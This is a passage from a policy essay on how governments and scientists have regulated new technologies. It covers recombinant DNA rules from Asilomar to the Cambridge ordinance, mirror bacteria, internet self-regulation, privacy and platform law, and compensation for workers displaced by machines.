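The conference also put off some experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Its most original idea was to use the bacteria themselves as a barrier, by breeding strains that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. This safeguard would still work if someone left an airlock open, because the bacteria that escaped would still be weakened. Berg and colleagues described the risk levels as provisional, and expected standards to be strictest at the beginning and to change as scientists learned more.

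NIH announced its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria, so spilling one might still leave 10,000 survivors. EK3 required researchers to confirm the strain's weakness by feeding it to animals.

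The guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded, so a drug company using its own money could ignore them. NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it was supposed to restrain research that it was funding. A similar conflict had just led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to renovate a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for P3 experiments, but some of its biologists objected. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who warned that something like Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day that NIH announced its guidelines. At the hearing he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand their abbreviations, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*.

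Vellucci was grandstanding, but he made a serious argument that no person or group had a monopoly on the interests at stake, and that everyone would have to live with the results whether the research went ahead in Cambridge or elsewhere. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), testified against the scientists who promised complete safety. He said the last person he would trust with his health was someone who denied there was any danger.

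The following month, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium until February 1977. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and could still impose a complete ban if the board failed to produce acceptable rules. David Clem, then a councillor, recalls in GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that the board slowed everything down and took the issue away from politicians who were playing to the crowd.

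The board had between seven and nine members, depending on the account. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a doctor, a scholar of urban development and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and none did biological research. According to Cambridge Day (2026), they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. In December the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed, with conditions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised its work.

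On 7 February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it. It banned experiments that needed stricter containment than a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria, and it required EK2 bacteria for every P3 experiment. Institutions had to train staff, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect laboratory bacteria living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Their safety committees had to include a technician and an outside member of the community. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would inspect laboratories, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close a facility.

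If NIH later lowered the containment level required for an experiment, the Cambridge committee had to approve the change before it took effect in the city. This protected residents if NIH was lenient with the scientists it funded.

Vellucci had proposed a total ban. When it failed, he voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, doubted that a ban would have worked. She said scientists who couldn't do the research in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

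Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that workers in a Harvard laboratory thought that, without the pause, they could have pursued a discovery that Californian researchers made in the spring of 1977. But outside scrutiny proved useful. NIH learned from a local citizen that the Harvard researcher Charles Thomas had been accused of working above his laboratory's containment level, and Harvard filed a report only afterwards. Investigators found that Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines but did not have NIH's approval for the experiments.

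In 1980 the council revived the review board to study commercial manufacturing. The next year the council extended the rules to companies, adding annual inspections of large facilities and health checks for workers. A 1993 amendment made it easier for changes to the federal definitions of recombinant DNA to take effect in the city. These changes count as approved if the health commissioner does not act on them within 60 days (Cambridge Public Health Department, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*, 2022).

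About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate who attended the hearing and later helped found the drug company Biogen, told GBH News that settled rules removed a lot of uncertainty for companies. Cambridge's experience counts against the idea that local regulation inevitably drives research away. It is weaker evidence that the ordinance caused the boom, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, and South San Francisco also became a biotechnology centre without such an ordinance.

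### Congress and the Coordinated Framework

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private". In 1975 he introduced a bill to set up a commission on new biomedical science. The Senate passed it the following May, but it died in the House. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 further bills between the release of the NIH guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law.

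Kennedy's 1977 bill was the most ambitious. It would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Six of the commission's 11 members would have been non-biologists. The Senate committee wanted the commission to be separate from NIH because NIH paid for much of the research.

Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that more than two dozen scientific groups had agreed on principles that conflicted with Kennedy's bill. The groups accepted federal legislation but wanted the health secretary to set the standards and local safety committees to include more researchers. They thought the bill gave laypeople too much power and exaggerated the danger. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist who led the effort, argued that in four years of experiments, adding foreign DNA had not made bacteria more dangerous and had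 sometimes made them less so. Some of the people who had first warned of the risk, including Berg, now thought they had overstated it.

The scientists had an interest in believing this, but later evidence largely supported them. At the time, their case was less complete. In 1978 King objected that NIH was relaxing its guidelines without a programme to measure the risks, although Berg and colleagues had called in 1975 for urgent research on whether such bacteria could survive outside a laboratory. The scientists may have changed their minds honestly, but they would have been more convincing if someone had done those studies first.

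Harvard's lobbying was harder to reconcile with deference. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard wanted a national law that would override state and local ones, and according to Chira it withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened that provision. The subcommittee's chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Harvard reasonably argued that researchers shouldn't have to choose a university by its local rules, but it was asking one political institution to cancel a decision by another that had listened to Harvard's scientists for months. A White House official said that Cambridge seemed to have found a workable compromise and that the administration would "hate to override" it.

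Congress passed no new statute, so NIH kept revising its guidelines and other federal agencies relied on existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved insulin made by recombinant bacteria in 1982 under ordinary drug law. In June 1986 the White House made this approach official in the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework divided responsibility mainly among the FDA for food and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides and certain microbes, and the Department of Agriculture for plants. The agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics and use, not by the technique that produced it.

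The framework put experienced regulators in charge without waiting for Congress, but it left gaps where older laws didn't fit. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, relied on its power to control plant pests, so in 2016 it decided it had no grounds to regulate a mushroom that a scientist had edited to brown more slowly. The mushroom was probably harmless, but the department based its decision on whether it might be a plant pest, not on a general review of its safety.

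### Did the scientists govern themselves?

The National Library of Medicine concludes that "the scientific community regulated itself" under NIH's guidance. On this reading, biologists noticed a possible danger, stopped work, wrote sensible rules and relaxed them as they learned more, while legislators debated unnecessary bills. Research went ahead, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to it anywhere.

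The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser dispute this in their essay for Issues in Science and Technology and in a longer version with notes (Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*). They argue that self-policing was a small part of a much longer negotiation. Residents and officials also debated rules in places including Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego, and they did not simply accept the scientists' proposals in any of them. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that oversight has to include people outside the research community, and that researchers and outsiders should review the rules together regularly as a technology changes.

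They are right that some of the proposed state and local controls became law. Cambridge, several other towns, Maryland and New York all passed them, although the National Library of Medicine wrongly states that none were enacted. Even the supposed self-regulation depended on a government agency that could withdraw a laboratory's funding.

Aidinoff and Kaiser are less convincing about the content of the rules. Cambridge took most of its requirements from NIH, which had taken much of its approach from Asilomar. Many American laboratories were also in places that never passed an ordinance. Scientists supplied most of the technical content, and the city council made it legally binding, including on companies that had not agreed to follow it. The council's contribution was large, because voluntary rules don't protect people from laboratories that decline to follow them.

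The good safety record doesn't settle the dispute. Recombinant bacteria turned out to be far less dangerous than people had feared, so neither the scientists' restraint nor the city's inspections were seriously tested. If the early fears had been correct, serious harm could have occurred in the two years between Asilomar and the ordinance.

### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar scientists planned for accidents but not for biological weapons. Peterson writes that fears of such weapons had eased by the early 1970s because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress towards a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the conference. But it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the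 Cambridge debate also completely ignored bioterrorism.

That is slightly unfair to the council, since Clem says its ban on P4 laboratories made germ-warfare research at that level impossible in the city. But a military laboratory could do the research elsewhere. Neither the scientists' rules nor the public negotiation that Aidinoff and Kaiser admire offered much protection against a government that wanted a weapon.

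The conference also did not address who would own the technique. Berg and colleagues noted only that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used it on a large scale. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method with others, both signed the 1974 letter calling for restraint. Stanford applied for a patent on their work that November, and in 1976 Boyer helped to found Genentech. There is no sign that money affected either man's judgment of the risks, and the moratorium delayed their own field. But by 1978 some of the scientists advising on how strictly to regulate the research had a financial interest in it, and Wald was complaining that some of its pioneers sat on the boards of companies that hoped to sell its products.

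The Supreme Court eventually decided part of the ownership question, though without a public debate like the one in Cambridge. In 1980 it ruled five to four that inventors could patent living organisms they had made. The majority said Congress could change the law if it disliked the result.

Cambridge didn't decide who would benefit either. Its board could inspect a laboratory but had no power over the price of insulin. Clem became one of the main property developers for the biotechnology companies that moved into the city. King told GBH News that the rules had improved public health and safety, and "certainly they didn't stop our colleagues from becoming millionaires". Aidinoff and Kaiser acknowledge in a note that the boom also exposed lasting inequalities in who gains from biotechnology. The most thorough public process in this history therefore addressed a safety risk but did almost nothing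 about the risk that the benefits would be shared unequally.

### Crops, embryos and mirror bacteria

Some of these omitted questions came up again when companies began selling genetically modified crops. European governments effectively stopped approving new ones from the late 1990s until 2004, even though scientific advisers had found several safe. In 2015 the European Union gave its members the right to ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half of them used it for some or all of their territory. This was a failure of regulation if only health risks should count, but voters may also care about how people farm and whether a few companies own the seeds, and a safety assessment can't determine how much those things should matter. People who disagreed with the experts were sometimes wrong about the science, sometimes concerned about these other issues, and often both.

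Legislators can also act before a debate ends. In December 2015 Congress attached a provision to a spending bill that stopped the FDA from considering applications to edit human embryos for pregnancy. The national academies had held an international meeting on the subject that month and were still studying it. Spivak and colleagues argue that Congress cut short a national conversation about whether such editing could ever be acceptable. Forbidding this technique was quicker than writing rules for recombinant DNA, perhaps because a ban needs no inspectors and, at the time, no industry opposed it.

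He Jiankui broke Chinese rules to produce the gene-edited babies of 2018, but those rules were weak. A court imprisoned him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made the procedure a specific crime. His experiment needed only a small team and a willingness to ignore his colleagues.

The latest call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems and predators that control ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They still supported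 research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

This group learned from some of Asilomar's omissions. It considered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, and it spoke while a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, before companies had products to protect. Scientists have since debated how early to stop the research, because a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, could help with drug research but would also be a step toward a mirror bacterium. No one has much to lose from restraint yet, so legislators have an unusually good chance to make it binding.

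## How governments left the internet to its developers

Cambridge's councillors insisted on a say in what biologists did, but in the 1990s Congress and the Clinton administration decided that the companies and engineers building the internet should write most of its rules. Government would step in only if they failed. Officials measured some of the results, so the internet is a useful test of how well developers regulate themselves when a government trusts them to.

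### Section 230

Two New York court rulings had given online companies a reason not to moderate. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an early online service, was no more responsible for a libel on one of its forums than a bookshop would be, because it had no chance to review the material first. In 1995 a state judge ruled against its competitor Prodigy, reasoning that it acted as a publisher because it screened its message boards. The Cato Institute calls the result the "moderator's dilemma". A company that removed some offensive posts risked liability for the ones it missed, even if most of its users wanted it to moderate.

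Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act to overturn the Prodigy ruling. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A second provision protects a service that removes material in good faith. If a diner posts a false claim that a restaurant poisoned her, the restaurant can sue the diner but usually not the review site. The site is still liable for anything it writes itself. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims.

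The Senate had preferred criminal penalties for indecent material, and the Supreme Court struck down two of them in 1997. Cox wanted no "Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, and Wyden argued that families would protect children better than officials could. Cox and Wyden hoped that companies would moderate once it was safe to do so, but Section 230 gives the same protection to companies that ignore abuse and those that work hard to remove it.

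The courts broadened the protection. Anonymous posts on America Online had advertised T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's phone number. He received death threats and asked the company to act, but in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue it over the posts. Congress could have required services to remove such posts once they knew about them, as European law later did, but it let the ruling stand. In 2019 Judge Robert Katzmann wrote that the immunity now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996" and that it might be time for Congress to reconsider it.

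### The private sector leads

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. The White House asked governments to encourage self-regulation and avoid new taxes on internet commerce, and warned that rules would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". It treated the slowness of legislatures as a reason for them to do less, though others have argued for speeding them up instead.

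The White House still wanted governments to protect copyright, enforce contracts and prosecute fraud. It also wanted countries to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Officials therefore understood part of the Collingridge dilemma, but they did not apply the same reasoning to companies that would profit from a lack of rules.

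Someone has to keep a single master list of domain names, the addresses people type to reach a website, or the same name could lead to different sites. For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had done much of this work under government contracts. In January 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the internet's root servers to copy the list from his computer instead of from the government's contractor, and they did. American officials made him reverse the change, which he called a test.

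In autumn 1998 the US Commerce Department handed management of the internet's domain name system to a new private nonprofit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Until 2016 a contract gave the department a check on changes to the central list of top-level domains, such as .com and .org. The system has worked well technically, but it's less clear whom ICANN answers to. Internet users elected five of its directors in 2000, though ICANN soon abandoned such elections. In 2020 it refused to let a private equity firm buy the registry for .org addresses, after nonprofits protested and California's attorney general urged it to reject the sale. The attorney general is an elected official with power over Californian charities, including ICANN, and that power probably contributed to the decision.

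Engineers also wrote the web's technical standards, mostly through voluntary bodies. One of them, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), welcomed the White House's plan and described an "amazing degree of synergy" between its work and the government's proposals (W3C, 1997). The consortium's standards let any browser open almost any site, and companies adopted them largely because incompatible products would have lost customers.

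The consortium did worse when a standard would have cost companies money. Engineers could agree on how computers should exchange data much more easily than on limits to the data companies collect. In 2011 the consortium began work on Do Not Track, a browser setting that would ask websites not to track a person from site to site. Advertisers had little reason to honour the request, most sites ignored it, and the consortium closed the project in 2019.

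### Privacy as a test of self-regulation

The White House preferred to let companies protect privacy themselves rather than regulate them, but it promised that if their efforts didn't work, "we will reevaluate this policy". It set no deadline and didn't say what would count as success.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, judged websites by whether they told people what they did with personal information (notice), let them refuse uses other than the one they had provided it for (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and kept it safe (security). In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 sites. In the sample that represented all American commercial sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about how they handled it.

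The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one within months. The law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. For everyone else, the FTC gave companies more time. It did so again in 1999, after a Georgetown University survey found that only 10% of sites posted disclosures that touched on all four principles.

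By early 2000, as the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported, companies had made progress:

| Share of sites that | Random sample of 335 busy sites | 91 of the 100 busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Met all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
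| Displayed a seal from a self-regulation programme | 8% | 45% |

The 88% is not directly comparable with the 14% of 1998, because the later sample included only busy sites. The FTC also judged most of these measures by what sites wrote, not by what they did with people's data. Even so, companies had been much quicker to publish privacy statements than to give people control over their information. Most sites had also not joined a seal programme, which mattered because these programmes were supposed to monitor companies.

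The commissioners voted three to two to issue the report, which asked Congress for a general privacy law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to giving up on self-regulation. The majority's economic argument did turn out to be weak. They warned that online commerce would not reach its full potential without privacy protection, and cited an estimate that fears about privacy could cost up to $18 billion in sales by 2002. Online shopping grew enormously without the law, but that doesn't show that shoppers were content with how companies used their data. In one survey the FTC cited, 92% of people in online households did not trust online companies to keep their information confidential, and 82% wanted government to regulate its use.

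Senators seemed interested at a hearing that week, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. But in 2001 the new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for a general privacy law and that he would concentrate on enforcing existing laws. Congress has since considered many bills. In 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to two, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californian politicians objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law, though about 20 states have.

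The FTC could punish companies that broke their promises. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. But this kind of enforcement can reward vague policies, because a company that promises people very little is less likely to break a promise.

The FTC took three years to find that companies had not met the White House's condition. The finding triggered no automatic response, because the White House had promised only to reconsider and Congress had promised nothing. If Congress had passed a law in 1997 letting the FTC write privacy rules once compliance fell short of a set level, companies would have had a reason to reach that level, and later deadlock in Congress would have mattered less.

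### What Facebook asked for

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, published an article in *The Washington Post* asking governments to take a more active role, with new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and people's ability to move their data between services. He suggested that other countries adopt a privacy law like the European Union's. A year earlier, newspapers had revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users without their permission.

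Facebook's lobbying was more selective. In 2018 it gave $200,000 to a campaign against a California ballot measure on privacy, then withdrew its support as criticism of the company grew. In 2021 Zuckerberg proposed that large platforms should keep their Section 230 protection only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook already employed thousands of moderators, so it could have met this requirement more easily than most competitors.

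The company, now called Meta, also wants a law that would make app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that this would protect teenagers across all the apps they use. The argument is reasonable, since one check is simpler than dozens. The law would also put much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores.

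The technology industry has been much less willing to accept a "duty of care", which would require platforms to design their services to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) reports that free-speech groups also oppose it, because they expect platforms to delete much lawful speech to avoid being sued. Opposition to the duty is therefore poor evidence of bad faith by itself. But most of the specific rules Facebook requested were ones it already nearly met or ones that would fall heavily on other companies. AI companies now make similar requests, which should also be compared with how they lobby.

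### Laws in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union acted sooner than the United States on privacy. It adopted a data protection law in 1995, and the stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and regulators can fine them up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, ten years after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about the transfers. Enforcement of a strong law can still be slow when one national regulator has to police several of the world's largest companies.

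The GDPR may also have helped some of those companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, so fewer companies received people's data, but the market share of Google, the largest supplier, grew. This makes Facebook's praise for the law easier to understand, although the GDPR also cost Facebook over a billion euros.

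In 2022 the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on platforms. A platform is still not liable for a user's illegal post that it doesn't know about, but it must act when it learns of one. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the act, for misleading "verified" badges and failing to give the public and researchers enough information.

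British ministers proposed internet rules in 2019. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. One of its first fines under the act was £20,000 against the American message board 4chan, for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British law couldn't bind it. Parliament can more easily regulate a global company with staff and income in Britain than a small foreign site with neither.

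Australia chose a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, major social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parliament passed the law about a week after ministers introduced it, which shows how fast a legislature can move when a measure is popular. Platforms closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. That figure doesn't show how many children left social media, because some had several accounts and others got around the checks, or whether those who left became happier or safer.

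### American courts act before Congress

In the United States, courts and state officials have so far forced more change than Congress. State attorneys general began investigating Meta in 2021, 11 years after Instagram's launch, and many of them sued in 2023, accusing the company of designing addictive features and misleading the public about safety. Because the suits targeted Meta's own conduct, the states could argue that Section 230, which concerns other people's content, did not protect the company.

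On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Companies may now have to fight cases for longer before winning them. In *section 230*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon argue that the law's main value was to end bad cases as early as possible. Early dismissal matters most for small sites, which might remove a lawful post if defending it in court would cost too much.

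Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, ending a trial and settling claims by nearly every state, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) describes a two-hour daily limit for children across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and an independent auditor to check the results. The press release calls the time limit a "hard cap", but Meta says a teenager can turn it off with a parent's permission.

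Meta has to pay about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok pay matching amounts and adopt similar restrictions: a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks. The condition could help children, who would otherwise move to another app.

A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the attorneys general had used a settlement to get what they could not get through legislation. The concern is fair for age checks, which can require companies to collect identity documents or face scans from adults as well. But most state attorneys general are elected, Meta consented, and a judge approved the terms. One undisputed weakness is that the settlement binds only Meta, for ten years at most.

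Congress had still not passed a wider law by mid-November. The House approved a children's safety bill in June, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that leading senators thought it did too little to hold large companies accountable. The Senate's alternative includes a duty of care, which the House bill's drafters left out partly because they doubted that courts would uphold it. In January the Senate passed a separate bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, but the House had not taken it up ten months later.

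Some senators hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill instead. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the bill contained a measure letting more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped their abusers. Arbitration clauses might still keep victims out of court. At a hearing about Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, Senator Josh Hawley said the company's terms forced families into private arbitration. He and Senator Richard Durbin had introduced another bill to stop this. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration does not reflect its safety record.

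### What light regulation gained and cost

The internet's growth is the most visible benefit that supporters credit to light regulation. American spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, and several of the world's most valuable companies started in this period or soon after. But China also produced enormous internet companies under strict censorship, so light regulation was clearly not the only way to build a large internet industry. It may have helped American companies grow, but they also had plentiful investment and a large home market.

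The case is stronger for open speech. Forums, review sites and Wikipedia publish what strangers write, and few could afford to check every sentence or defend every libel suit. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in the Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts*, thinks that without Section 230 the internet might have become a "walled garden" like 1990s cable television, though nobody can test that directly. Europe kept a lively internet while requiring services to act on illegal posts they knew about, so the United States could probably have protected people like Zeran better and kept most of these benefits.

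Some of the harms are well documented. The FTC counted how many sites collected personal data, and in 2024 Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI. Companies also send millions of reports of suspected child sexual exploitation each year to an American clearing house. Many of these reports concern copies of the same image, so their number is a poor guide to the number of victims, but the children in those images were clearly harmed. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, but generally doesn't require them to look for it. Even for well-measured harms, it is harder to say how much stricter rules would have prevented, since criminals would still commit fraud on a regulated internet.

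The effect of social media on teenagers' mental health is much more disputed. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Surveys like these can't establish cause, and a small average effect could hide serious harm to a few teenagers. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could test for cause better because Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college. But those students were adults using an early version of Facebook, so the finding may not hold for 13-year-olds watching short videos.

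In another experiment, Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The participants became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but also knew less about the news. When researchers working with Meta gave users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, their polarisation did not measurably change. So there is reasonable evidence that social media makes some people unhappier, but much weaker evidence that it caused the overall rise in teenage depression or in political hostility.

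The worst harm may have happened outside the countries that could regulate the companies. People used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar before and during the army's mass killings of 2017. In 2018, Facebook acknowledged that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence. Researchers can't say how many lives earlier action would have saved. The Rohingya had no vote in American elections and little influence over a company in California, so neither political institutions nor self-regulation gave them much protection.

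Vermeer classed the early internet as posing no risk to safety or security, but officials had already noticed other dangers. In 1997 the White House named privacy as a concern, particularly children's privacy, and within a year the FTC had figures on both. Congress acted quickly to protect young children, but it left companies in charge of almost everyone else's privacy long after the FTC had told it that they were falling short.

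## What governments did for workers displaced by machines and trade

Cambridge's councillors and the FTC dealt with dangers and intrusions, but not with people whose work a technology had made worthless. Economists have long had an answer to that problem, at least in principle. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and use the money to compensate those who lost income (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). The country would be richer and nobody in it would be worse off. The same argument applies when machines, rather than lower tariffs, cause the gains and losses.

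Kaldor argued only that governments could compensate the people who lose from a change, but a developer who leaves unemployment to politicians needs them to actually do it. The two claims are easy to confuse because economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

Whether the winners from a new machine can afford to compensate the workers it replaces depends on the cost of transferring the money. Suppose a machine is worth $100 million to its owners and customers and costs the workers $60 million. If each dollar of compensation costs another 20 cents in administration and weaker incentives, paying the workers in full takes $72 million and the winners keep $28 million. If it costs another 80 cents, full compensation takes $108 million, which is more than the machine is worth to the winners. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in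 *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that in that case it would be rational for workers to oppose the machine.

Korinek and Stiglitz also answer the objection that compensation interferes with the market. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be inventors or workers, they would insure themselves against being replaced, and the winners would owe the losers money under contract. But nobody can write a policy against an invention that doesn't exist yet, and once people can describe the invention, the premium is already high. A government that compensates displaced workers is therefore providing insurance that a better market would have sold them. This is a good reason for governments to pay, but it doesn't make them likely to, and Korinek and Stiglitz leave the politics aside as perhaps the harder question.

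### Wages in early industrial Britain

British workers waited a long time for a share of the gains from the first factories. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, which closed most of the gap for workers as a group. By these figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 before wages began to catch up. Other historians use different prices and occupations and find that wages began to rise earlier.

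Some workers never recovered. The weekly earnings of handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home, fell by more than half in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Power looms caused only part of this fall, because they were still rare before the 1820s and too many people had taken up weaving. But the looms ended any chance that the trade would revive.

The weavers asked Parliament for help several times. The House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808, and in 1812 Parliament made it a capital offence to break textile machines. In the 1830s a parliamentary committee supported regulating weavers' wages, but the Commons refused again. Britain's local poor relief was fairly generous for the time, but Parliament tightened it in 1834, when many weavers needed it. Very few workers could vote, so this record is weak evidence of how a democratic legislature would have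 treated them.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue that wages later rose because railways and other new industries created jobs as well as replacing workers, and because workers gained the power to claim a share of the profits as Parliament extended the vote in 1867 and 1884 and gave unions legal protection. Allen gives politics a smaller role. He thinks that high profits paid for investment in factories and machines, and that wages caught up once there was enough capital for the growing workforce.

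Acemoglu's *Written Testimony* (2023) to a Senate committee extends the argument about new work to the United States. Henry Ford used electrical machinery to automate craft work, but he also needed more people for technical jobs, planning, inspection and office work. Wages rose quickly for most groups from the 1950s to the early 1970s because automation and new tasks arrived together. Acemoglu argues that since about 1980, companies have used computers mainly to replace people. He attributes between half and three quarters of the growth in American wage inequality to automation.

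Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, reject that explanation. They blame weaker unions, a minimum wage that Congress let inflation erode, and long periods of high unemployment. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity grew unusually fast, and ordinary workers still got healthy pay rises because unemployment was low. This is evidence against the idea that rapid technological change by itself holds wages down. It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu's view that the effect depends on how companies use a technology.

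In all of these accounts, wages rose because of new work, more capital, or stronger bargaining, not because governments paid the people machines had replaced. Most of those who gained were not the people who had lost. A weaver's grandson who became a railway clerk was better off than the weaver had ever been, but the grandson's gains did not compensate the weaver.

### Norbert Wiener's letter and the automation debate

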